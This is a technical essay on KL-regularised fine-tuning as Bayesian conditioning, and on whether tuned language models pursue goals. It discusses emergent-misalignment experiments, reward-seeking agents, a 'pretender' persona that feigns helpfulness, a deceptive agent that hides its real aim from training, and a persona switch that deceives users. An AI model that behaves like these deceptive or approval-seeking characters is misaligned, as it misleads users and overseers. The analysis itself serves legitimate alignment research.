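AMC runs 15 copies of the agent in parallel. At one or two chosen steps, a separate and usually much smaller model estimates how much reward each trajectory will still collect. AMC then resamples 15 trajectories with replacement, in proportion to the exponential of their estimated value, which duplicates promising trajectories and drops poor ones. This is the same weighting rule as for tokens, applied to agent steps. With a perfect value function, the samples would approach the posterior as the number of trajectories grew.

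The value model learns from trajectories of the unmodified agent. It predicts ordinary future reward rather than the log of an average of exponentials, which would require several continuations from each state. A version closer to the exact formula scored about the same on one benchmark (0.332 compared with 0.347). But the training data came from the best of several attempts at each task, which already made the estimates optimistic.

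AMC's derivation treats the environment's transition probabilities as part of the policy. Its target posterior is therefore conditioned on luck as well as good choices, and in a random environment it differs from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. This matters less in AMC's actual use, because the method simulates many trajectories and keeps only the best. If 15 copies all take the gamble, there is a 79% chance that at least one wins. Selecting for luck works as long as the losing trajectories can be discarded without consequences, so it would not work for an agent that spends real money or sends real messages.

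The tests used three simulated environments: WebShop, where the agent buys a product that fits a description; SciWorld, where it carries out elementary science experiments; and TextCraft, where it makes items from recipes. The "best of 15" and AMC columns give the score of the best trajectory, chosen using the environment's own reward.

| Environment | Agent | One attempt | Best of 15 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
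| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
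| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt usually comes from making 15 attempts and keeping the best. The value model adds a further gain in eight of the nine cases, but this gain is the larger of the two only for Llama-3.2-11B on TextCraft. For GPT-5.1 on TextCraft, AMC did worse than keeping the best of 15. The researchers suggest that the agent was already so good that its trajectories gave the value model little to learn from, and that AMC then pruned some successful ones. Their analysis shows that AMC can do worse even with perfect forecasts. If one trajectory is certain to succeed and another is certain to fail, with a reward of 1 for success and β = 1, keeping the better of the two always succeeds. Resampling, however, draws two copies of the failure about 7% of the time.

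The researchers also compared AMC with reinforcement learning on SciWorld, using the same 3-billion-parameter model as the agent. AMC scored 0.133 with five trajectories and 0.216 with 20. The model trained with GRPO scored 0.182 in a single attempt and 0.187 as the best of 20. The paper's claim that AMC beats GRPO at the same number of trajectories is true at 20 but not at five, where GRPO scored 0.185. Training cost $148 for AMC and $395 for GRPO. However, running AMC with 20 trajectories cost $211, while a single attempt by the GRPO model at each test task cost about $5.

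## Does being a Bayesian update rule out pursuing a goal?

Agentic Monte Carlo samples from a posterior to make agents better at buying products and crafting items, so a Bayesian posterior can evidently be good at reaching goals. Anyone who infers from the Bayesian description that tuned models don't pursue goals has to say why they are different. Written out, the inference is:

- Tuning with a KL penalty produces the policy that maximises J.
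- That policy is the reference model, updated on the reward by Bayes' rule.
- A model that results from a Bayesian update only predicts text under some condition, and doesn't choose outputs for their consequences.
- Therefore the tuned model doesn't pursue a goal.

The identity proves that the best policy is the updated reference model. Even if training reaches this policy, the conclusion that the model doesn't pursue a goal depends on the claim that a Bayesian update yields only a predictor, and no theorem supports that claim.

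### The identity runs both ways

Maximising the penalised reward J(π) is the same task as approximating the posterior π*, because J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Concluding that a model has no goal because its training is inference would therefore be no better justified than concluding that it has one because its training is reward maximisation. Neither description alone shows whether the model has a goal.

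Control theorists used this mathematics for controllers with explicit objectives. Korbak and colleagues place their account in that tradition and also cite active inference, a related framework in which the agent is a generative model that minimises its KL divergence from a distribution encoding its preferred behaviour. Decision transformers use conditioning more literally. They are trained with supervised learning to predict a reward and then an output that earns it, so a user can condition on a high reward and sample a matching output. Hubinger and colleagues see no particular reason to expect such training to preserve a pretrained model's safety properties.

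Conditioning can even produce goal-directed behaviour from a reference model that has none. For example, suppose a walker is on a path numbered from 0 to 10, with a cliff at 0 and home at 10. Under the reference policy, the walker steps left or right with equal probability until it reaches one end, and from position 2 it gets home 20% of the time. The policy is then conditioned on getting home. A step right from position 2 raises the chance of getting home from 20% to 30%, so by the rule for tokens, the probability of that step rises by the same ratio, from 50% to 75%. From position 1, the conditioned walker always steps right. It gets home from every starting point between the two ends, and if home and the cliff swap places, conditioning on getting home leads it to the other end. For a walk starting at position 2, the conditioned policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only log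 5, or 1.61 nats.

The inference therefore needs a further premise. One candidate is that the reference model contains no goal-directed behaviour for the reward to select, but the walker example shows that this isn't enough by itself. Another is that the update is too small to produce such behaviour. That is also hard to rely on, because switching to a simple policy can require very little KL divergence. The last candidate is that the network carries out the update without choosing outputs for their effects, so much depends on how the network computes its outputs.

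### Objective, distribution and computation

Claims about what a tuned model is "really doing" can refer to its training objective, the distribution of its outputs, or the computation that produces those outputs.

The objective, J, is the quantity that training increases. The identity shows that its two forms, penalised reward and negative distance from the posterior, rank all policies the same way. But J is part of the training process, and a finished model can run without anything computing it. *Two notions of a goal* draws a similar distinction between success metrics, which shape an agent through feedback, and target states, which guide its actions. If training stops before deployment, the agent still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback.

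The identity gives the exact probability that the best policy assigns to each reply. It excludes very little, since any policy that gives every reply nonzero probability is the posterior for some reward. Training also measures J only on the prompts it uses, so the objective doesn't determine what a network does with very different prompts. Goal pursuit would matter most on those prompts, because pursuing a goal means changing methods when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that their conditioning hypothesis is about how a tuned model generalises, not how much reward it gets.

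The identity is least informative about how the model computes its replies. A model that gives the courteous reply half the time might have stored that probability, might be imitating a clerk who is courteous on some days, or might be estimating what the rater will approve of. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists nine internal structures that a pretrained language model might have, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, and a deceptive agent that predicts text well only so that training won't change its real aim. According to the paper, interpretability research, rather than theory, will probably show how models turn their knowledge into predictions.

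### A frozen model with a filter

Rejection sampling draws replies from the reference model and passes them through a filter that favours high rewards. This produces the target distribution without changing the network's weights. In the four-reply example at β = 0.25, the user sees reply D 98% of the time, although the network generates it in only 1% of draws.

This supports part of the inference. If the reference model pursued no goal before we added the filter, it still pursues none, because the network hasn't changed. So a distribution concentrated on high-reward replies doesn't prove that a network has acquired a goal.

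However, the model and the filter together form a system that selects replies. At β = 0.25, it generates about 98 drafts for every one it keeps. If developers change the reward, the system keeps different replies from the same drafts. If the reward measured whether a customer bought something, the system would select replies for their consequences, even though neither the model nor the filter plans anything.

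A tuned network has to produce good replies without the filter. In the four-reply example, it could do this by storing four new probabilities. For unfamiliar prompts, it needs some way to distinguish the replies the filter would keep before it finishes writing them, since each token's probability must reflect the reward still to come. A large set of habits might be enough, or the network might develop an internal estimate of the rater's approval. Rejection sampling shows that the target can be reached without a new goal in the network, but it doesn't show that tuning gets there in the same way. Rejection sampling is also easier to control, because developers can inspect a separate filter or switch it off, whereas tuning mixes the selection into the weights that generate the text.

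### Does reward become the model's aim?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues on other grounds that training on reward need not produce a reward-seeker. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing it without reward.

The essay's main example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. Each press makes similar actions more likely in similar situations, which builds up routines for recognising trash and picking it up. If the AI later learns that the button causes these updates, it could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened routines for handling trash, and none of them leads it to press buttons.

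Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because such selection favours everything that accompanies reward just as strongly. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training selects equally for reaching red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Turner also sets aside the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, because they assume that an agent explores far more than any real one could.

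This argument supports the distinction between an objective and a computation without relying on Bayes' rule or a KL penalty. But its conclusion is only that reward probably won't be the agent's main aim. The AI in the example would still be pursuing a goal, since Turner expects it to steer towards futures in which the trash is in the can, and even to avoid the button because pressing it would change what it cares about.

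Critics also dispute the claim about reward. They argue that whenever the behaviour that earns the most reward in training differs from doing the task well, an agent that aims at reward scores higher, so training should favour it once it understands its situation. If raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one, for example, an agent that aims at approval scores higher than one that aims at the truth. Language models also differ from the AI in the example because they have read about rewards, raters and AI training before any reinforcement learning starts. Turner accepts that if an agent already makes some decisions to get reward, training can strengthen that tendency, and notes that the essay doesn't analyse pretrained language models. The behaviour of the o3 checkpoints depended more and more on beliefs about the grader, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

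### Goal-directed characters in the prior

The reference model probably has some goal-directed behaviour already, because people with goals wrote the text it learned from. Marks and colleagues give an example in which the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some representation of what David wants and how he might get it.

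A Bayesian update can make such characters more common. Suppose the reference model is a mixture of an unhelpful writer, a sincere helper, and a pretender who acts helpful to gain the user's trust. The unhelpful writer's replies earn a reward of 0 and the helper's earn 3. The table shows the share of replies from each character when the pretender's replies also earn 3, and when the pretender flatters the raters and earns 4.

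| Character | Reference | Pretender earns 3, β = 1 | Pretender earns 4, β = 1 | Pretender earns 4, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful writer | 80% | 17% | 15% | under 0.001% |
| Sincere helper | 19% | 79% | 74% | 26% |
| Pretender | 1% | 4% | 11% | 74% |

Every column is an exact posterior, and tuning has added no goal that the reference model lacked. But with the weak penalty, most replies come from a character with a hidden aim.

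When the helper and the pretender write identical replies, exact conditioning keeps their odds at 19 to 1. The objective J doesn't require this ratio, because it depends only on the replies and is the same for any split between the two. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about real tuning. Rewarding helpfulness might select the condition "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" and "the following text is helpful" fit the same feedback. Likewise, a reward for images that people find beautiful might lead a model to predict a more beautiful world, or to predict a sycophant seeking the rater's approval.

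To make the condition clearer, they suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of the probability people assign to an output having some property, or at least using a bounded reward. Neither change distinguishes between two characters that give the same replies.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also considers how tuning could replace a predictor with an agent. Training might repurpose the mechanism that predicts people who plan. It might also favour an agent because an agent is simpler. A prompt states its condition in the input, but a tuned model must store the condition in its weights, and the right description of a helpful agent may be long. An agent with a simple goal could take less space if it worked out each time what it had to do to get through training. According to the paper, the conditioning hypothesis is more likely to hold if the result of training depends heavily on the starting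 point, which is a predictor. In that case, a KL penalty or some continued pretraining could help preserve the model's general ability to predict text.

### Evidence from personas

Most tests of whether fine-tuning works by selecting characters have studied emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. This looks like an update on evidence about the code's author, since insecure code suggests malice when nobody requested it but not when it is a teaching example.

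Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

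Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features in four open-weight models to a sample of one million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The goal-directed characters are therefore in the training text, and changing a model's internal activity can bring them out.

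*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared this explanation with a rival one. The rival explanation is that broad misalignment is a by-product of optimisation, because some weights that serve the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. In the experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical replies after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that represent who is speaking.

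Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more misalignment than the by-product explanation could easily account for. This makes sense if the data is evidence about a character, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be bad in general.

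Other results from the same study fit the selection account less well. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have prevented misalignment partly by preventing learning. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% when the code was described as educational. If fine-tuning were an update on the author's intentions, the educational description should have led to less misalignment. Nadaf also extracted the directions from an instruction-tuned model, so they may not come from pretraining.

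If fine-tuning only changed how likely each character was, a model told to play a particular character should still play it as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. The consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 75% across four model families. After training on secure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 48% of the time, and consistency fell by an average of 60%. Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning in general, but both kinds of fine-tuning did more than change how likely each character was. These models still did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge.

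Marks and colleagues report a finding that more directly challenges the view that a tuned model is purely a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water, and had it continue the text from just before the result. It wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning script 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the pretrained version usually gave each result about 50%. The task that follows shouldn't affect a prediction of a fair coin flip. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that the model has acquired preferences of its own, or that it now predicts stories in which events tend to turn out as the Assistant would prefer, which would still be a kind of conditioning.

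They also describe how selection among characters could serve an aim that none of the characters has. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob when asked about them. Bob answers honestly and Alice is never asked, but the system as a whole deceives the user. The switch between Alice and Bob is like the filter in rejection sampling, but is inside the network.

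Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on narrow and often harmful data. They show that training can change a model by selecting a character, but not how much of KL-penalised preference tuning works that way.

### Measuring goal-directedness

One test of the conditioning hypothesis is whether tuned models behave more like agents than pretrained ones do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes questions to ask them, such as what a model would do if people wanted to shut it down, or whether it wants money. But a predictor conditioned to imitate an agent would also give agent-like answers. The paper therefore suggests comparing models with people, since a model that is much more agentic than any person is probably not just predicting one. Such a model might still be predicting an unusually agentic character, and a deceptive model could hide its aims.

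Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behaviour with measurements of internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to move through small mazes, one step at a time, to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. It adapted its route to reach the same end, as a goal-directed system should.

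Also, when the door was removed and the key had no use, it still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Going for the key looks more like a habit from the training data than pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity, to test whether the model acted on an internal map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed maze. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right in the reconstructed one, so many errors may reflect an inaccurate map rather than a weak goal. However, the real maze accounted for slightly more of the moves overall, about 87%. Editing the activity changed the model's choices only when the researchers edited every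 layer at once, so they couldn't establish that the model uses the decoded map.

The goal in these mazes came from the prompt. A model that accurately predicted a competent player's moves would also find the key and open the door, and the study didn't include a pretrained version of the model to show what tuning had added.

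## What does the argument concede when the penalty is weakened or removed?

The view that a tuned model is a conditioned predictor depends on the reference model, which is the predictor being conditioned. The weight on the KL penalty, β, affects how much of the reference model's behavior the tuned model keeps, and many recent training runs set β close to zero or drop the penalty.

### The target as β falls

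To compare two outputs, divide one's probability under the target by the other's. Z cancels, which leaves

log(π*(y1)/π*(y2)) = log(π0(y1)/π0(y2)) + (r(y1) − r(y2))/β.

The first term does not depend on β, while the second grows without limit as β approaches zero. In the four-reply example, the log ratio of D to A under the reference model is −3.91. The reward difference of 3 adds 0.3 to this at β = 10, 3 at β = 1, 12 at β = 0.25 and 3,000 at β = 0.001.

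Two outputs are equally likely when β equals their difference in reward divided by their difference in log reference probability. As β falls, D overtakes A at 0.77 and B at 0.59, and below 0.59 it is the most common reply. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, checked this rule in a small simulation. One good output had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but a log reference probability 1.90 lower. The formula puts the switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the trained policy's more likely output did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

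If a single output has the highest reward, the target converges to that output alone as the penalty approaches zero. The limit is still an exact posterior: the reference model conditioned on giving the best output. But the reference model now matters only in that it must give this output a nonzero probability. The limit would be the same if D had a reference probability of one in a billion instead of one in a hundred. Reward models return real numbers and seldom produce exact ties, so for ordinary RLHF the limit is one fixed reply to each prompt.

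With a yes-or-no reward, ties are everywhere. Dymetman proves that the target then converges to the filtered model, which keeps the reference model's proportions among the passing outputs. If the reference model passes with probability p, the target passes with probability

μ = p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β)).

| Reference model passes | Target, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
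| 1 time in 10 | 23% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | under 0.001% | 2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 7% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0, the objective is just the pass rate and no longer refers to the reference model. As with the reward for the word "Paris", the filtered model then scores no higher than a model that repeats a single correct answer. So a tiny penalty and no penalty have different optima, even though the two models' scores differ only slightly under a tiny penalty.

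In Dymetman's example of five outputs, the reference model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and is wrong the other half of the time. The filtered model scores higher on J than a policy that always gives the first correct answer, but only by 1.61β. At β = 0.001 the difference is 0.0016, when the reward runs from 0 to 1, and sampling noise could easily hide it.

A weak penalty also changes which imperfect policy is better. Suppose one policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers, while another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. The more varied policy has the higher J only if β is above about 0.06. Below that, the other policy's extra five percentage points of accuracy outweigh its lack of variety. This matters whenever a network can't represent the filtered model exactly.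 Dymetman shows such a network collapsing onto one answer as β falls.

### Do common settings specify a collapsed model?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that when tuned models lose variety, they are often correctly solving the problem that developers set. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target distribution at β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely. Outputs with equal rewards also keep their reference ratio at every β, so a correct solution that starts out a hundred times rarer than another stays a hundred times rarer however weak the penalty is.

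The argument from small differences is convincing for learned rewards, where a difference of 0.1 may be mostly noise. The argument from ties is weaker as an account of collapse, because when correct answers have equal rewards, the target has exactly as much variety among them as the reference model had. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability, which developers may well want but conditioning does not provide.

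Their simplest language-model experiment also suggests that the target isn't the whole explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up printing only one of the numbers, in most cases 1, which the untuned model favoured. The runs that settled on 2 reversed the untuned model's preference. The target can't do that at any β when the rewards are equal, so something in the training process must have contributed.

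Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. Developers choose a threshold for a good output, and take as an anchor, z, the good output that the reference model finds most likely. Every good output y then gets the reward

r(z) + β log(π0(z)/π0(y)).

Substituting this into the target gives each good output a weight of π0(z) exp(r(z)/β), which doesn't depend on y. The rarer a good output was, the larger its bonus, so all good outputs end up equally likely. In the two-number task, many MARA runs printed 1 and 2 about equally often.

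MARA's gains were smaller on open-ended tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests and scored it on creative prompts with a reward model not used in training. The untuned model scored 1.17, GRPO 1.32, and MARA 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The untuned model and GRPO both averaged 4.0 distinct replies, and MARA averaged 4.1 or 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA scored no higher than GRPO on a measure of variety in meaning. In drug design, MARA found 4–12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the variation between runs was about as large as the gain.

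MARA's target still has the form of a posterior, but the added term cancels the prior among good outputs. Anyone who adopts it has decided that the relative probabilities the reference model assigns to those outputs are not worth keeping.

According to the same paper, the exponential formula depends on the direction of the penalty. If developers penalise KL(π0, π) instead of KL(π, π0), the optimum is βπ0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.1, a model at this optimum passes 91% of the time, compared with 99.96% at the usual optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated the reversed penalty by accident. If so, the optimum for some models trained with a KL penalty was not the Bayesian posterior.

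Researchers also disagree about what the direction of the divergence explains. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety in GRPO to the reverse KL, which it describes as reinforcing the first good solution found. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this common view, arguing that the reverse KL drops peaks of the target only when the model is too inflexible to match them all, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks.

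### Resetting the reference model

Developers sometimes replace the reference model with the latest tuned model and continue training. If the reward stays the same, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so the target after k rounds is π0 exp(kr/β), up to a constant. Repeated rounds of DPO have the same effect.

In Bayesian terms, this counts the same evidence several times. In the letters example, counting the same thank-you note a second time would raise the probability of courtesy from 50% to 80%, and a third time to 94%, though nobody has learned anything new. A second round is a proper update only if its reward reflects something that the first round's reward left out.

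*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes a long training run that relied on resets. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and trained it on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and one reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. Between stages, they also added data, changed the reward for unfinished answers and varied the number of samples, so some later rounds brought in new evidence.

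Their β was 0.0001, so a rise of 0.01 in the average reward offsets 100 nats of divergence. Even before any reset, then, the target was practically the filtered model. They still found that the penalty gradually came to dominate the loss and slowed learning until they reset the reference. They also credit the penalty with keeping training stable and outputs varied. With β this small, the penalty probably affects the course of training much more than it affects the optimum.

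### Training without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and several universities, dropped the KL term for training models to reason at length. It argues that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, which removes one of the original reasons for the penalty. Its system raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from near zero to 50%, compared with 30% for a basic version of GRPO. The paper adds its other techniques one at a time but doesn't test removing the penalty separately, so we can't tell how much the removal contributed.

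*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes dropping the penalty as common practice and drops it too. Where developers keep the penalty, they usually make it weak. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001 for school mathematics problems. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) reports a coefficient of 0.04 for DeepSeekMath, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model. If passing earns 1 more reward than failing, the formula for the target multiplies the odds of passing by exp(25), or about 70 billion, even at 0.04. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. When 15 of 16 answers pass, that gap of 1 becomes about 4.

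Direct comparisons don't all favour removal:

- Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained a small vision-language model both ways. Without the penalty it learned faster and did better on a reasoning test for most of the run, but its performance later declined while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model was also better on general tests throughout. They attribute the decline to forgetting.
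- Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game with several values of β. The best were 0.0075 and 0.01. Accuracy was clearly worse at 0.04 and no better at smaller values, where the answers became shorter and sometimes contained no reasoning.
- *Target Policy Optimization* found that GRPO's error rose during training when the reward was sparse and there was no penalty. The penalty in that test measured distance from the policy that had produced the latest samples, so the result shows the value of small steps rather than of staying near the original model.

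Hong and colleagues weakened the penalty for correct answers to harder questions. Their model improved from 57.8 to 66.2 on the reasoning test and from 47.6 to 48.9 on a general one. In Bayesian terms, the prior now counts for less where it is most often wrong. The method therefore no longer corresponds to one update of fixed strength, though it may be sensible engineering.

### What still ties an unpenalised model to its start

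The starting model still influences the result after the penalty is removed, because most training algorithms restrict each update and developers stop training at some point. In an idealised case, these two limits together reproduce the KL penalty exactly. Suppose each update maximises the average reward minus c times the KL divergence from the current policy, which means the reference model is reset after every update. After k updates, the policy is the target for β = c/k. With c = 100, the four-reply model would reach the β = 1 target after 100 updates and the β = 0.25 target after 400. Stopping earlier is therefore equivalent to using a stronger penalty.

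Real algorithms only loosely resemble this. PPO and its relatives clip the change in each token's probability, but Lian stresses that clipping can't guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. Clipping also gives rare tokens less room to rise. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% before the incentive to raise it further disappears, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% to give rare tokens more room.

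Ordinary gradient ascent can favour common answers even without clipping. In a policy stored as a table with one adjustable score per answer, the gradient for each score is the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two correct answers start at 40% and 10%, the first one's score rises four times as fast, so the ratio of their probabilities grows although their rewards are equal. Exact conditioning would keep that ratio at four to one.

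The strongest tie to the starting model may be that the model learns only from answers it produces. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every answer in a GRPO group fails, none differs from the group average, so the reward gives no direction for the update. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 fails entirely 98% of the time. For one that it solves once in a million attempts, only one group in about 62,500 contains a success. According to the formula, a penalty of 0.001 would let the model solve either problem almost every time, but in practice the model may never produce a correct answer to learn from.

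### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

The selection view may survive without a penalty if training only makes the starting model's own solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

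The starting model could solve almost every AIME problem that the trained model could. For two of these problems, the researchers measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the starting model, and found that they resembled answers it was already likely to give. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the starting model's success. When the researchers read its reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning beat its starting model at every k.

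These findings support the claim that RLVR mostly selected existing solutions, but the fall in coverage counts against exact conditioning. Such conditioning would never lower the pass rate on a training problem below the reference model's, so it couldn't lower pass@k either. In the controlled runs, which had no KL penalty, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Restoring a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 similar but made pass@128 much lower.

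Pass@256 also cannot show that a solution is absent. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 tries, but the chance is 23% at a success rate of 0.1% and 2.5% at a rate of 0.01%. And since a language model gives some probability to every text, every possible solution is "already there" in this sense, so the description doesn't rule any out.

Reweighting is also harder to distinguish from new ability when a solution has many steps. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct choices and the starting model makes each one correctly 50% of the time. It finds the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate for each choice to 95%, the model finds the proof 36% of the time. Each correct step was already common before training, but in practice the model can now do something it couldn't before.

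Later work reports gains from longer or better-directed training. The NVIDIA run took about 16,000 GPU-hours and raised single-attempt accuracy by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Single-attempt gains are compatible with either side of the dispute, although the gain on puzzles is so large that calling it "sharpening" is uninformative.

Cai and colleagues directly measured the wider range of solvable problems. They used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond the model's limit, and gave the model a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of them. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

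This shows that post-training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not that reinforcement learning discovered the solutions. The teacher supplied new patterns of reasoning, and GRPO made them reliable. In the Bayesian description, imitation changed the prior and reinforcement learning then reweighted it, much as demonstrations come before the penalised stage in RLHF. Cai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning has little basis for finding a strategy when every attempt fails. They also cite studies in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range without a teacher, so the 2025 result is best read as a finding about particular training recipes rather than a limit on the method.

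### From a strong penalty to none

A strong penalty leaves the argument's account of the output distribution mostly intact. By the formula, an output's probability can grow by a factor of at most exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. In the four-reply example at β = 1, that factor is 20, so a habit that the reference model shows once in a million replies stays rare. However, the model also gains little reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) observes that the penalty restricts the size of a change but not its direction, so even a small change may be a bad one.

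When the penalty is weak, the identity remains exact but supports much weaker conclusions. The target is still a posterior, but the reward determines nearly all of it, and the reference model matters mainly for choosing among outputs with equal reward. "Selected from behaviour that the model already had" may then refer to behaviour with a prior probability of 10^−40. The formula therefore doesn't show that tuning preserves the character of the original predictor. Showing that requires evidence about what the highest-scoring outputs are like.

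When training is short and has no penalty, a defender of the Bayesian description has to give up the theorem and argue by analogy. Small steps and early stopping can keep a model close to its starting point, and the results of Yue and colleagues suggest that they often do. But there is no β that specifies the result in advance, so developers would have to measure how far the model has moved and check whether equally good answers have kept their old proportions. In several of these experiments, the proportions had changed.

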